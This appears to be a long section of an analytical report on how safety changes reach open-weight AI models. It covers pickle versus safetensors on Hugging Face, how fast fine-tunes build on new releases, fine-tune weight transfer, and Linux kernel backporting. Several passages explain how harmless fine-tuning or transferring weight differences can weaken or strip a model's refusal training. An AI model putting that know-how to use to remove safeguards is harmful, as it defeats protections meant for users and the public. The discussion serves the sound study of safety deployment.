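Some people who liked safetensors cared little about security. One developer wrote that the precaution mattered less than the fact that the files "are loaded much faster into WebUI", an interface for generating images. Siddiq and colleagues report that others avoided the format because they expected it to be slower or incompatible with their software. Speed therefore attracted some developers, but one comment is weak evidence of how many, and the timing of the switch is at least as consistent with the change of default.

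### How much pickle is left

Three studies counted file formats on Hugging Face at different times: *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), Kellas and colleagues (2025), and *DITTO* by Qin, Li and colleagues (2026).

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* | 22,834 model files in 4,023 repositories | 59% in unsafe formats, including some besides pickle |
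| Kellas and colleagues | Repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, March 2025 | 44.9% contained pickle, and 21% had only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | 10,023 repositories with over 1,000 downloads a month, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contained pickle |

Kellas and colleagues' 45% covers popular repositories, old and new, while Qin and colleagues' 9% covers only new ones, so pickle use did not fall from 45% to 9% in a year. As a rough illustration, if all 16,661 repositories in the March 2025 count had stayed popular and the 10,023 new ones had joined them, about 32% of the total would contain pickle. The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues checked doubtful files and excluded 580 that turned out not to need pickle.

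*PickleFuzzer* (2026) reports that monthly downloads from repositories containing pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, though the number of repositories counted also grew about sevenfold. Of those 2.1 billion downloads, 1.7 billion were from repositories that also offered safetensors, which recent versions of Transformers load when both formats are available. The remaining 400 million or so are more worrying because they came from repositories with only pickle, where users had no safer file to load.

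Some of these projects are prominent. Kellas and colleagues found 29 pickle-only models among the 100 most downloaded, and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. The most popular new pickle file that Qin and colleagues found is from OpenAI and has 7.2 million downloads a month. Kellas and colleagues say pickle persists because developers are familiar with PyTorch, conversion is difficult, and the format is flexible. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library Flair, save custom Python objects that safetensors can't hold.

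Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files by accident. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek released Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of all three with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A derivative's weights may therefore be safe to load even when another file in the same folder is not.

Users don't seem to choose models by format, either. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a sample of 66,909. Safetensors was more common among the most downloaded tenth, but the difference barely counted as a small effect.

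### Protection without conversion

Even if every honest developer converted, attackers could go on uploading pickle files. Users are safe from those only if their software refuses to open pickle files or limits what they can do. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default allowed a pickle file to use only a short list of approved functions. This protects people who load old files without requiring the files' owners to do anything.

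However, the restriction breaks some models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4% had at least one file that the restricted loader would reject. Flair's maintainers responded by switching the restriction off in their library, so people who load models through Flair lose the protection. As more models are converted to safetensors, people need fewer harmless pickle files, so blocking the remaining pickle files causes less disruption.

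### Why behaviour is harder to change

Safetensors does well on every term of the condition G > C + L from the first section. The gain in speed, G, is often small, but the cost of switching, C, is close to zero for anyone whose software does it automatically. L is also close to zero, because Hugging Face describes the contents of the two formats as the "exact same data", so a correctly converted model gives the same answers as before. Only developers who need custom objects lose anything. Nobody needs to keep pickle to preserve a model's behavior, which is why some users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 kept the old weights. Switching also protects the person who switches, as an ordinary software patch does.

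Converting a model is also easy to delegate, because the old file already contains all the weights and anyone can check the result by comparing the numbers. Rebasing a fine-tuned model, by contrast, usually requires its author's training data, and comparing files can't show whether the result is good enough.

Fewer than one in seven owners accepted the conversion, although by this reasoning almost all of them should have. The condition applies only to developers who weigh up the options, and many owners probably never looked at the request. Defaults worked better for new models because they took effect even if nobody was paying attention. An upstream developer can't rely on defaults to spread a change in behaviour, since no default setting in a software library will retrain somebody else's model.

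## How fast developers move to new base models, and what moving costs

A new base model spreads only when developers choose to build on it, whereas a new file format can spread through software defaults. Choosing a new model is easiest at the start of a project, when there is no work to redo. Developers therefore quickly build new derivatives on new releases, while many working products stay on an old model for years.

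Hugging Face's growth gives a rough idea of how the number of new models compares with the number that already exist. In the first seven months of 2026, the site went from 2.43 million public models to 2.96 million, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news account of the company's summer report. At that pace the site gains about 900,000 models in a year, which would then make up 27% of the total. Even if all of them contained a safety change introduced upstream at the start of the year, the other 73% could still lack it. This count exaggerates the problem, though, because most of the models get little use. About 86% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads.

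### How soon developers build on a new release

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, counted the fine-tuned models that developers uploaded in each month after a base model's release. They borrowed a formula from research on scientific citations, because a paper usually attracts a burst of citations soon after publication and fewer later. Their version gives the total number of fine-tuned models, c, at t months after release:

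c(t) = exp(λ × Φ((ln t − μ) / σ)) − 1

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The "relative fitness" λ sets the final total, exp(λ) − 1. The "immediacy" μ sets how soon the fine-tuned models arrive, and the "longevity" σ sets how widely their arrivals are spread over time.

The timing matters a lot to an upstream developer who wants to correct a model after launch. For example, two hypothetical base models with λ = 6 and σ = 1 would each end up with about 400 fine-tuned models.

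| Months after release | Fine-tuned models, fast case (μ = 0) | Fine-tuned models, slow case (μ = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| 3 | 177 | 19 |
| 6 | 323 | 92 |
| 12 | 387 | 244 |
| 24 | 401 | 359 |

If the base model's developer publishes a corrected version after six months, downstream developers will already have built 80% of the eventual fine-tuned models on the uncorrected version in the fast case, and 23% in the slow case. A safety change can therefore reach many more derivatives if it is in the first release.

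Bhandari and colleagues describe both patterns in real base models. Interest in some surged at first and then declined, while "latecomers", such as some of IBM's models, attracted little fine-tuning at first and much more later. The formula fitted most models reasonably well, but for a few the best-fitting λ was 100,000 or more, which would mean an impossibly large number of fine-tuned models.

The formula may also forecast poorly. Bhandari and colleagues used 20 days of data to predict that DeepSeek-R1 would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, which looks far too high. By comparison, Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025), writing for the data project AI World, put the combined 2025 downloads of all the Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters at just over 750 million.

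Fine-tuning is also very concentrated. In the study, 52 of the 4,121 base models, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of the fine-tuned models. Bhandari and colleagues identified fine-tuned models by their tags and names, so they missed some. This concentration helps bundling, because a safety change in a few dozen releases could enter most new fine-tuned models. But upstream developers can't be sure in advance which releases those will be, so they would have to put the change in all their releases.

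Public attention fades even faster. Hugging Face (2026) wrote in its spring report that engagement with an open model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. The figure comes from a 2025 paper by Choksi, Mandel and Benthall. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* describes "nomadic communities" that move from one model to the next, and argues that the lack of robust communities makes open models harder to govern. If the upstream developer discovers a flaw three months after launch and posts a warning on the model's page, many of the people who built on the model will probably have stopped checking that page.

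A company can keep attracting derivatives by releasing new models often, as Alibaba does. The number of Qwen derivatives rose from about 113,000 in March 2026 to more than 170,000 by December. The later figure comes from 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's autumn report. Hugging Face says that successive releases have kept DeepSeek competitive, and that organisations that stop improving their models tend to lose share quickly. Each release gives the upstream developer another chance to get a safety change into new derivatives, but it doesn't change those already built on earlier releases.

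### What people still download

The most downloaded models on Hugging Face are mostly old. The AI Wire reports that none of the top 25 by downloads was published in 2026, and that 13 dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most liked models. According to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, likes go mainly to new releases, whereas downloads go to smaller, older models that companies have already built into their production systems.

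Some of the 13 models are probably from before 2022, because Hugging Face lists 2 March 2022 as the creation date for models that were on the site before then. The language models GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018) both have that date, so Bhandari and colleagues left them out of their growth curves to avoid distorting the results.

But these models provide little evidence of how long people keep using chatbots or image generators. One of them, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that software can search for texts with similar meanings. It doesn't generate text, so refusal training doesn't apply to it. Replacing it would also take extra work, because a company would have to convert its whole document collection again with the new model. Many of the most downloaded models are small models of this kind,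 and models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads.

The 1.55 billion downloads also represent far fewer than 1.55 billion users. Hugging Face had 13 million registered users in 2025, so there were roughly 120 downloads per registered user. Most of the downloads probably came from automated systems, which Hugging Face acknowledges inflate the download counts of small models.

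Evidence on text-generating language models shows a similar but less dramatic pattern. Praas and colleagues report more than 500 million downloads in 2025 for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, which Meta released in 2024. That exceeds Lambert and Brand's lifetime total for all Llama models as of March 2026, so the two teams must have counted different files, and the exact number is doubtful. Still, both found heavy use of models that Meta had already replaced, just as Stable Diffusion 1.5 outlasted its successors.

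Many downloads of old models may come from products whose owners never decided to stay on them. A developer writes the model's name into a program once, the program works, and it keeps downloading the same file. To move such a product to a better model, the base model's developer first has to get the product owner's attention.

### Whether models are going out of date faster

Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, measured how long researchers keep using a language model. The study covers 62 open and closed models and 108,514 papers that cite them. Trišović used GPT-4.1-mini to separate background citations from use of a model in the research, such as labelling documents with it or fine-tuning it. This left 22,504 papers that had used one of the models.

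*Time to peak* is a model's age when its use is highest. *Lifespan* is the length of the unbroken period around the peak in which use is at least half its highest level. For example, if 20, 60, 100, 70 and 40 papers use a model in its first five years, its use peaks in the third year and stays above half the peak from the second year to the fourth. Because lifespan is measured relative to each model's own peak, a model popular with a few linguists can have the same lifespan as one that thousands of computer scientists use.

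Trišović estimated the peak age for each release year by fitting a curve that rises and then falls. Adding the peak age to the release year gives the approximate date of the peak.

| Models released in | Age at peak use | Approximate date of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years | Start of 2023 |
| 2020 | 3.4 years | Mid-2023 |
| 2021 | 2.9 years | End of 2023 |
| 2022 | 2.0 years | Start of 2024 |
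| 2023 | 1.5 years | Mid-2024 |

In a separate analysis of 57 individual models, Trišović found that time to peak was 27% shorter and lifespan 23% shorter with each later release year. Other characteristics, such as whether a model had open weights, explained little of the difference between models that remained after accounting for release year.

This trend may not continue. All five groups peaked within about eighteen months of each other, so one wave of much better models in 2023 and 2024 could have displaced the older ones all at once. That would make the 2023 models look shorter-lived than the 2019 models even if the general pace of replacement had not changed.

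The data also stop at the end of 2025, and Trišović left out models whose use was still rising, so the estimates could not include a 2023 model that will peak after four years. To check for this, Trišović required longer periods of observation, and the trend weakened only modestly. Missing data therefore probably don't explain the whole trend, but the check doesn't rule out a single wave of replacement.

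Faster turnover would help an upstream developer spread a safety change. Suppose developers replace their derivatives at a steady rate and always build on upstream's latest release. If each derivative stays in use for four years, a quarter will be on a new release after one year. If each stays in use for 18 months, two thirds will be. The old version also loses users sooner, which is one of the conditions for bundling to work. But this assumes that developers stay with the same upstream company, and faster turnover gives them more chances to leave.

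Scientific papers may also overstate how fast deployed products change. A researcher can easily choose a new model when starting a study, so papers mostly reflect new projects. A hospital that installed a document classifier in 2022 may still use it every day without publishing anything. Trišović also points out that researchers may stop citing a model once it is a standard part of their software, which would make older models seem to disappear sooner than they do.

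Trišović compared how much models from before 2022 were used in 2025 with their peak use. The ten that had kept the largest share of that peak were all pretrained models, not fine-tuned ones. The comparison covers only 26 models, but it suggests that mistakes in pretrained weights could last a long time, as could the benefits of a good data filter.

### What moving costs

Quantized copies are the easiest derivatives to move to a new release, and third parties often make them in place of the original developer. The AI Wire counted 28,531 copies of Qwen models in GGUF, a format for running models on ordinary computers. Qwen had published only 54 of them. *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre and colleagues (2025) describes a growing layer of these intermediaries between the companies that make base models and the people who use them. Intermediaries can bring a new release to ordinary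 users quickly, and their copies normally keep whatever refusal training the release had.

The computing needed to fine-tune a model can be fairly cheap. For a 2025 study, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues made three language-specific versions of Llama, each using 14,500 to 16,700 training examples and four data-centre GPUs. If a developer has lost the training examples or never had them, collecting them can cost far more than reusing existing ones.

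Then the developer has to test the result for both safety and quality, because findings from the old model may not hold for the new one. Testing tools can also go out of date. Trišović cites work by Singh and colleagues in which language models fine-tuned to grade other models' answers did poorly on answers from newer models.

Prompts can need rewriting too. Developers adjust them until a particular model follows them, and write software to read its answers. If the old model replied with only a number and the new one adds a sentence, a program that expects a number may stop working. The fix may take minutes, but someone has to find the problem first, and a large product may have hundreds of prompts.

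Adapters make it harder to move to a new base model in stages. A company might have one base model and 40 adapters, one for each customer. The adapters take up little space, so a single server can hold the base model and all 40. When the company adopts a new base model, it needs enough memory to keep both models running until it has retrained and tested every adapter.

Some developers lack the hardware to run the new model. Hugging Face reports that the average size of downloaded open models rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of very small models. As with Llama 4, a safety change that comes only in a large model doesn't reach developers who can't run it.

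The work of moving also affects which releases developers choose. Suppose moving takes 20 days and the new model saves two days a month, so the developer recovers the time in ten months. If the developer expects an even better model in six months, it makes sense to skip this release, because waiting gives up 12 days of savings but avoids a 20-day move. More frequent releases therefore don't speed up adoption in proportion. They do give developers a recent version to move to whenever they are ready, and that version will include the safety change as long as upstream keeps it in every later release.

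Moving to new base models is hardest for people with the least money and staff. According to Trişović's study, well-funded laboratories can manage repeated moves, but researchers in the humanities, the social sciences and poorer institutions find them harder.

### Adding an old fine-tune to a new model

Developers may be able to avoid some of the retraining with simple arithmetic. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted the weights of an old base model from those of its fine-tuned version, and added the difference to a new base model:

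Δ = (old fine-tuned model) − (old base model)

new fine-tuned model ≈ (new base model) + Δ

For example, if fine-tuning changed one weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the difference is 0.03. If the same weight is 0.48 in the new base model, adding the difference makes it 0.51. Repeating this for every weight needs no training examples and takes very little computing. The two base models must have the same structure, so that each weight in one has a counterpart in the other.

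Lin and colleagues first tried this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They took the difference between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.0 and added it to pretrained Llama 3.1. The table shows the percentage scores.

| Test | Llama 3.1, pretrained | Llama 3.1 with Llama 3.0's difference added | Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
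| MATH (competition maths) | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

The new model followed instructions better than Meta's own version and was slightly better at advanced science, but it was much worse at competition maths. The difference can only carry over what the older model learned in fine-tuning, and Meta had presumably improved the maths training between the two releases.

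Lin and colleagues also studied a situation closer to an ordinary downstream developer's. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 8B Instruct separately on Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, and added each resulting difference in weights to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They tested the models on multiple-choice questions in each language.

| Language | Old fine-tuned model (Llama 3.0) | New model without fine-tuning (Llama 3.1) | New model with the old difference added |
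|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

For Turkish, adding the difference raised the new model's score by 15.5 points, but only to the level of the old fine-tuned model. The arithmetic made moving cheap without giving the developer a better score as a reason to move. For Sinhala, the new model was already better than the old fine-tuned one, and adding the difference made it slightly worse. A Sinhala developer would do better to use Llama 3.1 Instruct as it is, which would also keep Meta's refusal training undisturbed. (Random guessing would score about 25%, so the Malagasy and Sinhala models were not very good in any version.)

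The method can fail badly when the base models are too different. Lin and colleagues tested this on five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. Three came from the first stage of training, on general web text, and two from a later stage with more high-quality and scientific text. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same maths problems, then added the resulting weight changes to the other checkpoints.

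The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths without fine-tuning. Adding the difference from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly better than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Adding the difference from the earliest checkpoint instead lowered the score to 19.6%, even though the earliest and last checkpoints were versions of the same model with identical structures and fine-tuning data.

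Lin and colleagues found that transfer works best when the two models are *linearly connected*, which roughly means that moving the first model's weights in a straight line to the second's would give a working model at every point along the way. The number of training steps between two models is a poor predictor of this. Moving a difference from the middle of the second stage back to the end of the first, only about 6,000 steps earlier, gave no improvement. Moving one between two first-stage checkpoints more than 300,000 steps apart helped a little. The change in training data probably mattered more than the amount of training.

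A developer who still has the training data can instead use the method as a starting point for further training. After more fine-tuning, the checkpoint that had dropped to 19.6% reached 78.6%, three points higher than fine-tuning without the old difference. Lin and colleagues also found that training from such a merged model generally took fewer steps. If a new base model came out every few months, a developer could carry forward the previous difference each time and train only briefly, which would lower the cost of each move.

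### What happens to the refusals

Lin and colleagues' main tests measured capability, so they don't show whether a transferred fine-tune changes how a model responds to harmful requests. This matters for bundling because a method that makes a new model cheaper to adopt could also leave out that model's safety change.

In the first Llama experiment, the developer gets Llama 3.1's pretrained weights, including any effect of Meta's newer data filter, but the refusal training comes from Llama 3.0, as part of the weight difference. The developer does not use the Llama 3.1 Instruct weights, which contain Meta's newer refusal training. So if a new release has its safety change in the instruction-tuned weights, a developer can adopt the better pretrained model and keep the old refusals.

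In the Turkish experiment, the developer does start from Llama 3.1 Instruct, with its newer refusal training, but adding the old weight difference might weaken the model's refusals. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and whatever causes this is part of the difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning. The developer could check fairly easily by comparing the new model's answers to harmful requests before and after the addition, and then with those of a normally retrained model.

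The same reasoning applies to models that people have fine-tuned to remove refusals. If the difference transfers, the effort needed to remove a safety change from the next release (R in the earlier condition) falls to almost nothing. The transfer would probably work best between minor versions of the same model, which are also the easiest for everyone else to adopt.

Transferring changes from a newer model to an older one could help with derivatives that stay on older base models. When Lin and colleagues added Llama 3.1's difference to pretrained Llama 3.0, the older model scored 44.7% on competition maths, compared with 28.8% for Meta's own Llama 3.0 Instruct. It matched or beat Meta's version on five of the six tests. Llama 3.1's difference also contains Meta's refusal training, along with everything else the model learned after pretraining. If the refusals transfer as well as the maths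 does, the upstream developer could backport a safety change together with an improvement that downstream developers want.

The upstream developer could also try to publish a patch containing only the safety change. It would train the old instruction-tuned model on new refusal examples, subtract the old weights from the new ones, and release the difference, perhaps as a small adapter. Owners of existing derivatives could add the patch without needing their original training data. The models would be closely related, and Lin and colleagues had the most success with such models. But a derivative's own fine-tuning might interfere with the patch, so each owner would still have to test the result for safety and quality.

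Such a patch would make the safety change easier to adopt but wouldn't give most owners much reason to want it. Most owners didn't respond to proposals to convert their files to safetensors, even though the conversions weren't supposed to change how the model behaved. A patch that adds refusals would require owners to accept a change in behavior as well. It would probably appeal most to companies that already want a safer product but can't afford to move to a new model.

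## Linux distributions: taking fixes alone or taking whole new versions

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system, controlling the hardware and keeping programs from interfering with one another. Companies and volunteer groups combine it with thousands of other programs into complete systems called *distributions*, such as Ubuntu, Debian and Fedora. When kernel developers fix a security hole, a distribution can add the fix to the version it already uses (backporting) or move to a newer version that includes it (rebasing). Both choices are common, so the two can be compared in Linux, which isn't yet possible with open-weight models. Distributions that take whole new kernels usually get the fixes sooner, but they also get the new bugs, and many businesses pay for a system that avoids these bugs.

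### How a fix reaches a distribution

Kernel developers put new features and fixes into one main line of development, called mainline. Every few months they split off a *branch*, a separately maintained copy that takes only fixes. They maintain most branches for two to three months, but some *long-term branches* for as long as six years. A branch gets a small release every week or two. For example, 6.12.85 is the 85th small release on the 6.12 branch.

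A fix has to enter mainline first. The maintainers of a long-term branch then copy it if their branch has the same bug, and distributions built on that branch copy it from there. A distribution that needs a fix sooner can also take it directly from mainline.

Linux distributions can take a fix alone because a typical fix is a few lines of text with a note explaining what they do. The rules for long-term branches exclude changes of more than 100 lines. A maintainer can read the fix, apply it to an older version and test the result. Safety training changes a huge number of weights at once, and nobody can tell by reading them which ones make a model refuse.

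Developers can also attach two labels to a fix. "Fixes" identifies the earlier change that caused the bug, so maintainers can tell whether their branch predates that change. Developers use "Cc: stable" to ask maintainers to consider the fix for older branches.

### Speed and new bugs

*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the best comparison of the two approaches. It covers 21 kernel branches from eight distributions: Ubuntu, SUSE, Oracle, Amazon, Debian, Android, Fedora and Arch. Red Hat is missing because it doesn't publish the change history needed for the study. The Android branches are Google's common ones, before phone makers alter them and add their own delays.

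*Patch delay* is the time from a fix's appearance in mainline to its appearance in the distribution. If a fix enters mainline on 1 March, a long-term branch on 20 March and Ubuntu on 10 May, Ubuntu's delay is 70 days. *Patch rate* is the number of fixes a branch takes per day. The *bug inheritance ratio* is the share of new mainline bugs that end up in the branch, where a bug means any change that later needed a fix. Li and colleagues identified these bugs from the "Fixes" labels. They checked 50 of the labelled changes by running test programs on Ubuntu kernels, and 45 triggered the bug.

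Fedora and Arch rebase onto a new major kernel version every two to three months. Almost all fixes reached them within 100 days, because each rebase brings in every fix mainline has by then. It also brings in mainline's bugs, so their bug inheritance ratio is 100%.

The other six distributions stay on one major version for years. Their branches inherited between 1.7% and 17.6% of new mainline bugs. The table compares the branches built on either of two neighbouring versions, with the kernel developers' own long-term branch for reference.

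| Branch | Kernel version | Fixes taken per day | New mainline bugs inherited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term branch | 5.4 | 19.9 | 6.3% |
| Android | 5.4 | 18.5 | 5.8% |
| Ubuntu | 5.4 | 18.9 | 6.6% |
| Amazon | 5.4 | 19.0 | 6.9% |
| Oracle | 5.4 | 24.7 | 11.4% |
| SUSE | 5.3 | 35.0 | 14.3% |

Even these branches inherit some bugs, because fixes can contain mistakes and because some distributions also copy a few features, such as support for new hardware. Oracle seems to reduce the problem by checking whether a change has since needed a correction before copying it. Within a day, Oracle fixed 60% to 70% of the faulty changes it had picked from mainline, compared with 3% to 6% at SUSE.

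Fixes took longer to reach distributions that stayed on one version. About 20% of fixes took 100 days or more at Amazon and Android, and about 20% took more than 300 days at SUSE.

SUSE therefore waited longest and also inherited the most bugs of the six. But the delay figures include only fixes that eventually arrived. If SUSE takes a fix after a year, its average delay rises, whereas a fix that Amazon never takes has no effect on Amazon's average. SUSE took far more fixes than anyone else, so some of its late ones may be fixes that the others never took.

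The bug inheritance ratio also starts from zero when a distribution creates its branch, so it ignores bugs already in the kernel, which matter a lot when comparing the two approaches. In an example with invented delays, a distribution that takes whole versions gets each fix 30 days after it appears in mainline, while one that stays on its existing version gets it after 100 days but inherits only 7% of new bugs. Each day that users have a bug whose fix is already public counts as one bug-day.

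| Bugs that mainline fixes | Taking whole versions | Staying on one version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 old, 100 new | 6,000 bug-days | 10,700 bug-days |
| 100 old, 400 new | 15,000 bug-days | 12,800 bug-days |

With these delays, staying on the old version is safer only if new bugs outnumber old ones by more than about three to one. This estimate is only a rough guide because it treats all bugs as equally dangerous and assumes that every fix arrives. It also leaves out the reason many businesses stay on an old version, which is that new bugs can crash a working system even without an attack.

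### Why fixes arrive late

Some of the delay comes before the distributions are involved. Li and colleagues found that maintainers of long-term kernels took about 30% of fixes out of order, after they had already taken a fix that entered mainline later. They had presumably overlooked these fixes at first among the few hundred changes that enter mainline each day. Fixes taken in order all arrived within 80 days, while half of those taken out of order took more than 100 days.

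The overlooked fixes were much less likely to have a label. On the 5.15 branch, 81% of the fixes taken in order had at least one of the two labels, compared with 26% of those taken out of order. The overlooked fixes were also larger, with 29% exceeding 75 lines, compared with 9% of the rest. When a change has no label, a neural network called AUTOSEL predicts whether it is a fix, and a maintainer then checks whether the branch needs it.

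Labels probably do help maintainers apply fixes faster, since maintainers say they use them. But developers may also be more careful to label the fixes they consider serious, and maintainers would hurry with those anyway. Li and colleagues want developers to label more fixes and researchers to build tools that label them automatically. Around 300 people contribute to the kernel for the first time in each new version, and many of them don't know the rules.

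The other main cause was that distributions sometimes paused copying fixes. Ubuntu normally copies them from a long-term branch in batches, but on Ubuntu 18.04 it once went 144 days without copying any. Oracle's longest pause was 233 days. Ubuntu's maintainers told Li and colleagues that the company had been busy with other important work.

During Ubuntu's pauses, though, its staff picked 1.7 fixes a day for publicly listed vulnerabilities, up from 0.58 at other times. So when time was short, they put known security holes first and let the general fixes wait. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but it is possible only because they can take fixes one at a time, and it depends on somebody having recognised that a fix closes a security hole.

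### Other software in Debian and Fedora

A distribution has to maintain much more than a kernel. Debian contains over 89,000 packages and Fedora over 33,000, nearly all written by outside projects. *Vulnerability management in Linux distributions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examines how the two handle security vulnerabilities in these packages. The researchers studied in detail a random sample of 345 vulnerabilities that both had fixed.

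Upstream projects alerted Debian to 58% of the vulnerabilities and Fedora to 59%. By the time a distribution's maintainers started work on a vulnerability, a fix was already available in 303 of 345 cases for Debian (88%) and 262 for Fedora (76%).

Debian's maintainers applied a customised patch for 42% of the vulnerabilities, and Fedora's did so for 11%. Fedora more often waited for upstream's next release and adopted all of it. In one case, Debian released its patch 54 days before Fedora, which was waiting for the new upstream version.

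That is the opposite of what happened with the kernel, where Fedora was faster. The release schedule probably explains the difference. A kernel branch gets a release every week or two, but a small project might publish one or two a year, and a finished fix goes unused until the next release. A safety change would be delayed in the same way if a model developer saved it for its next big release.

Across all the vulnerabilities, Debian took a median of 20 days to release a fix and Fedora took 27. The difference is weak evidence about which approach is better, because Debian's records show no testing time for 60% of vulnerabilities. Its automated tests run in a separate system that doesn't send results to the bug tracker.

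Debian's security team can also fix abandoned projects. It fixed 1,707 vulnerabilities, about 8% of the total, in packages that had no maintainer when the reports came in. The team didn't need an owner's reply because Debian controls what it ships, whereas Hugging Face could only send conversion requests to the owners of old model files.

Coverage still varies a lot between distributions. Messmer, a developer who compared several of them in July 2026, argues that Fedora does well because it supports each release for only about a year, so upstream developers are usually still maintaining the software in it. Red Hat supports its releases for longer but limits them to packages that its staff can handle. Ubuntu promises fixes for a "main" set of packages but also enables a much larger "universe" set by default, without the same promise, and most users don't know the difference. Messmer criticizes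 Debian most, because it keeps distributing programs after upstream developers have stopped maintaining them and doesn't tell users which ones will get fixes.

### Copy Fail

A bug called Copy Fail tested both approaches in spring 2026. It came from a 2017 kernel change made to speed up encryption, and it let anyone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of that machine. *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (CERT-EU, 2026) dates the mainline fix to 1 April and the public announcement, which included a working attack, to 29 April.

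On the day of the announcement, only the newest branches had the fix. James (2026) pointed out in *Re: CVE-2026-31431*, a message to a security mailing list, that every kernel version between 4.14, where the bug first appeared, and 6.18 was still unprotected.

Fedora users who had installed their updates were safe, because Fedora had already moved to kernel 6.19.12, which contained the fix. One of its developers explained this in the forum thread *Friends, any news on update for copy fail CVE*. Users hadn't been told that this update was special. In the update notice, *kernel-6.19.12-100.fc42*, jforbes (2026) mentioned only "a number of important fixes across the tree".

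*Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)*, by the security company Tenable, shows that Arch had the fix too by 30 April. Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat were still working on theirs, and Debian and Amazon were vulnerable. CERT-EU's report that no distribution had shipped a fixed kernel overlooked Fedora and Arch. The bug's finders had tested their attack on an Amazon kernel, version 6.18.8. By 30 April the 6.18 branch had a fix, but in 6.18.22, fourteen small releases later.

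The fix didn't apply cleanly to older kernels because the surrounding code had changed over the years. One developer tried to adapt it, gave up and used a workaround. Other developers posted working versions on 30 April, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the long-term branches, promised releases within about an hour. FOSS Force (2026) later listed fixed releases on branches as old as 5.10.

The distributions then had to build and ship their own kernels. Ubuntu first sent out an update that switched off the faulty component, as Stanescu (2026) describes in *Fixes available for CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail)*. That is a useful stopgap if few programs need the component, but James passed on a warning that one widely shared method of disabling it failed on some business kernels because the component was built into them. Red Hat reports speeding up its fixes even though it rated the bug below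 "Critical" (*RHSB-2026-002 Cryptographic Subsystem Privilege Escalation*, 2026). One of Ubuntu's kernel notices with the fix, *USN-8277-1* (2026), is dated 19 May.

In this case, the distributions that took whole versions did better, because their users got an important security fix in a routine update without anyone having to notice it. The fix had been public since 1 April, and an attacker who studied it could have worked out how to break into older kernels.

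This is only one bug, though, and taking whole versions has the advantage with old bugs like it. The people who found it had also told the kernel developers but not the distributions. With a couple of weeks' notice, Red Hat and Ubuntu might well have had fixes ready on the day of disclosure.

### Too many fixes to choose from

Copying fixes one at a time requires knowing which ones matter, and this is getting harder. Security researchers track vulnerabilities by their CVE numbers in a public catalogue. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs*, the kernel's developers give a number to almost any bug fix because they often can't tell whether an attacker could use the bug. SUSE's Meissner (2026) says in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the developers had issued more than 4,500 numbers by the end of 2025, and that SUSE had to automate much more of its work to cope.

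In July 2026, 432 Linux kernel CVEs were published in little more than a day. Kroah-Hartman puts the normal rate at 13 a day in his reply to a June proposal, *Shifting the x.y.z Stable Tree to a Continuous, Signed Patch-Stream Model*. Schaumann (2026), in *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, took the 432 as proof that organisations could no longer rank individual kernel changes by importance. Kroah-Hartman (2026) replied in the same thread that they were a backlog from weeks of conferences and holidays. But he also said that AI was finding more and more bugs, and predicted at least 18 difficult months.

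Kroah-Hartman advises running the latest kernel everywhere. He says anyone who can't should pay a company for support or use a free system such as Debian. But he doesn't consider picking fixes hopeless. A computer can compare the files each fix changes with the files a given system uses, which normally leaves about 10% of the fixes to consider. Most business distributions already do something like this.

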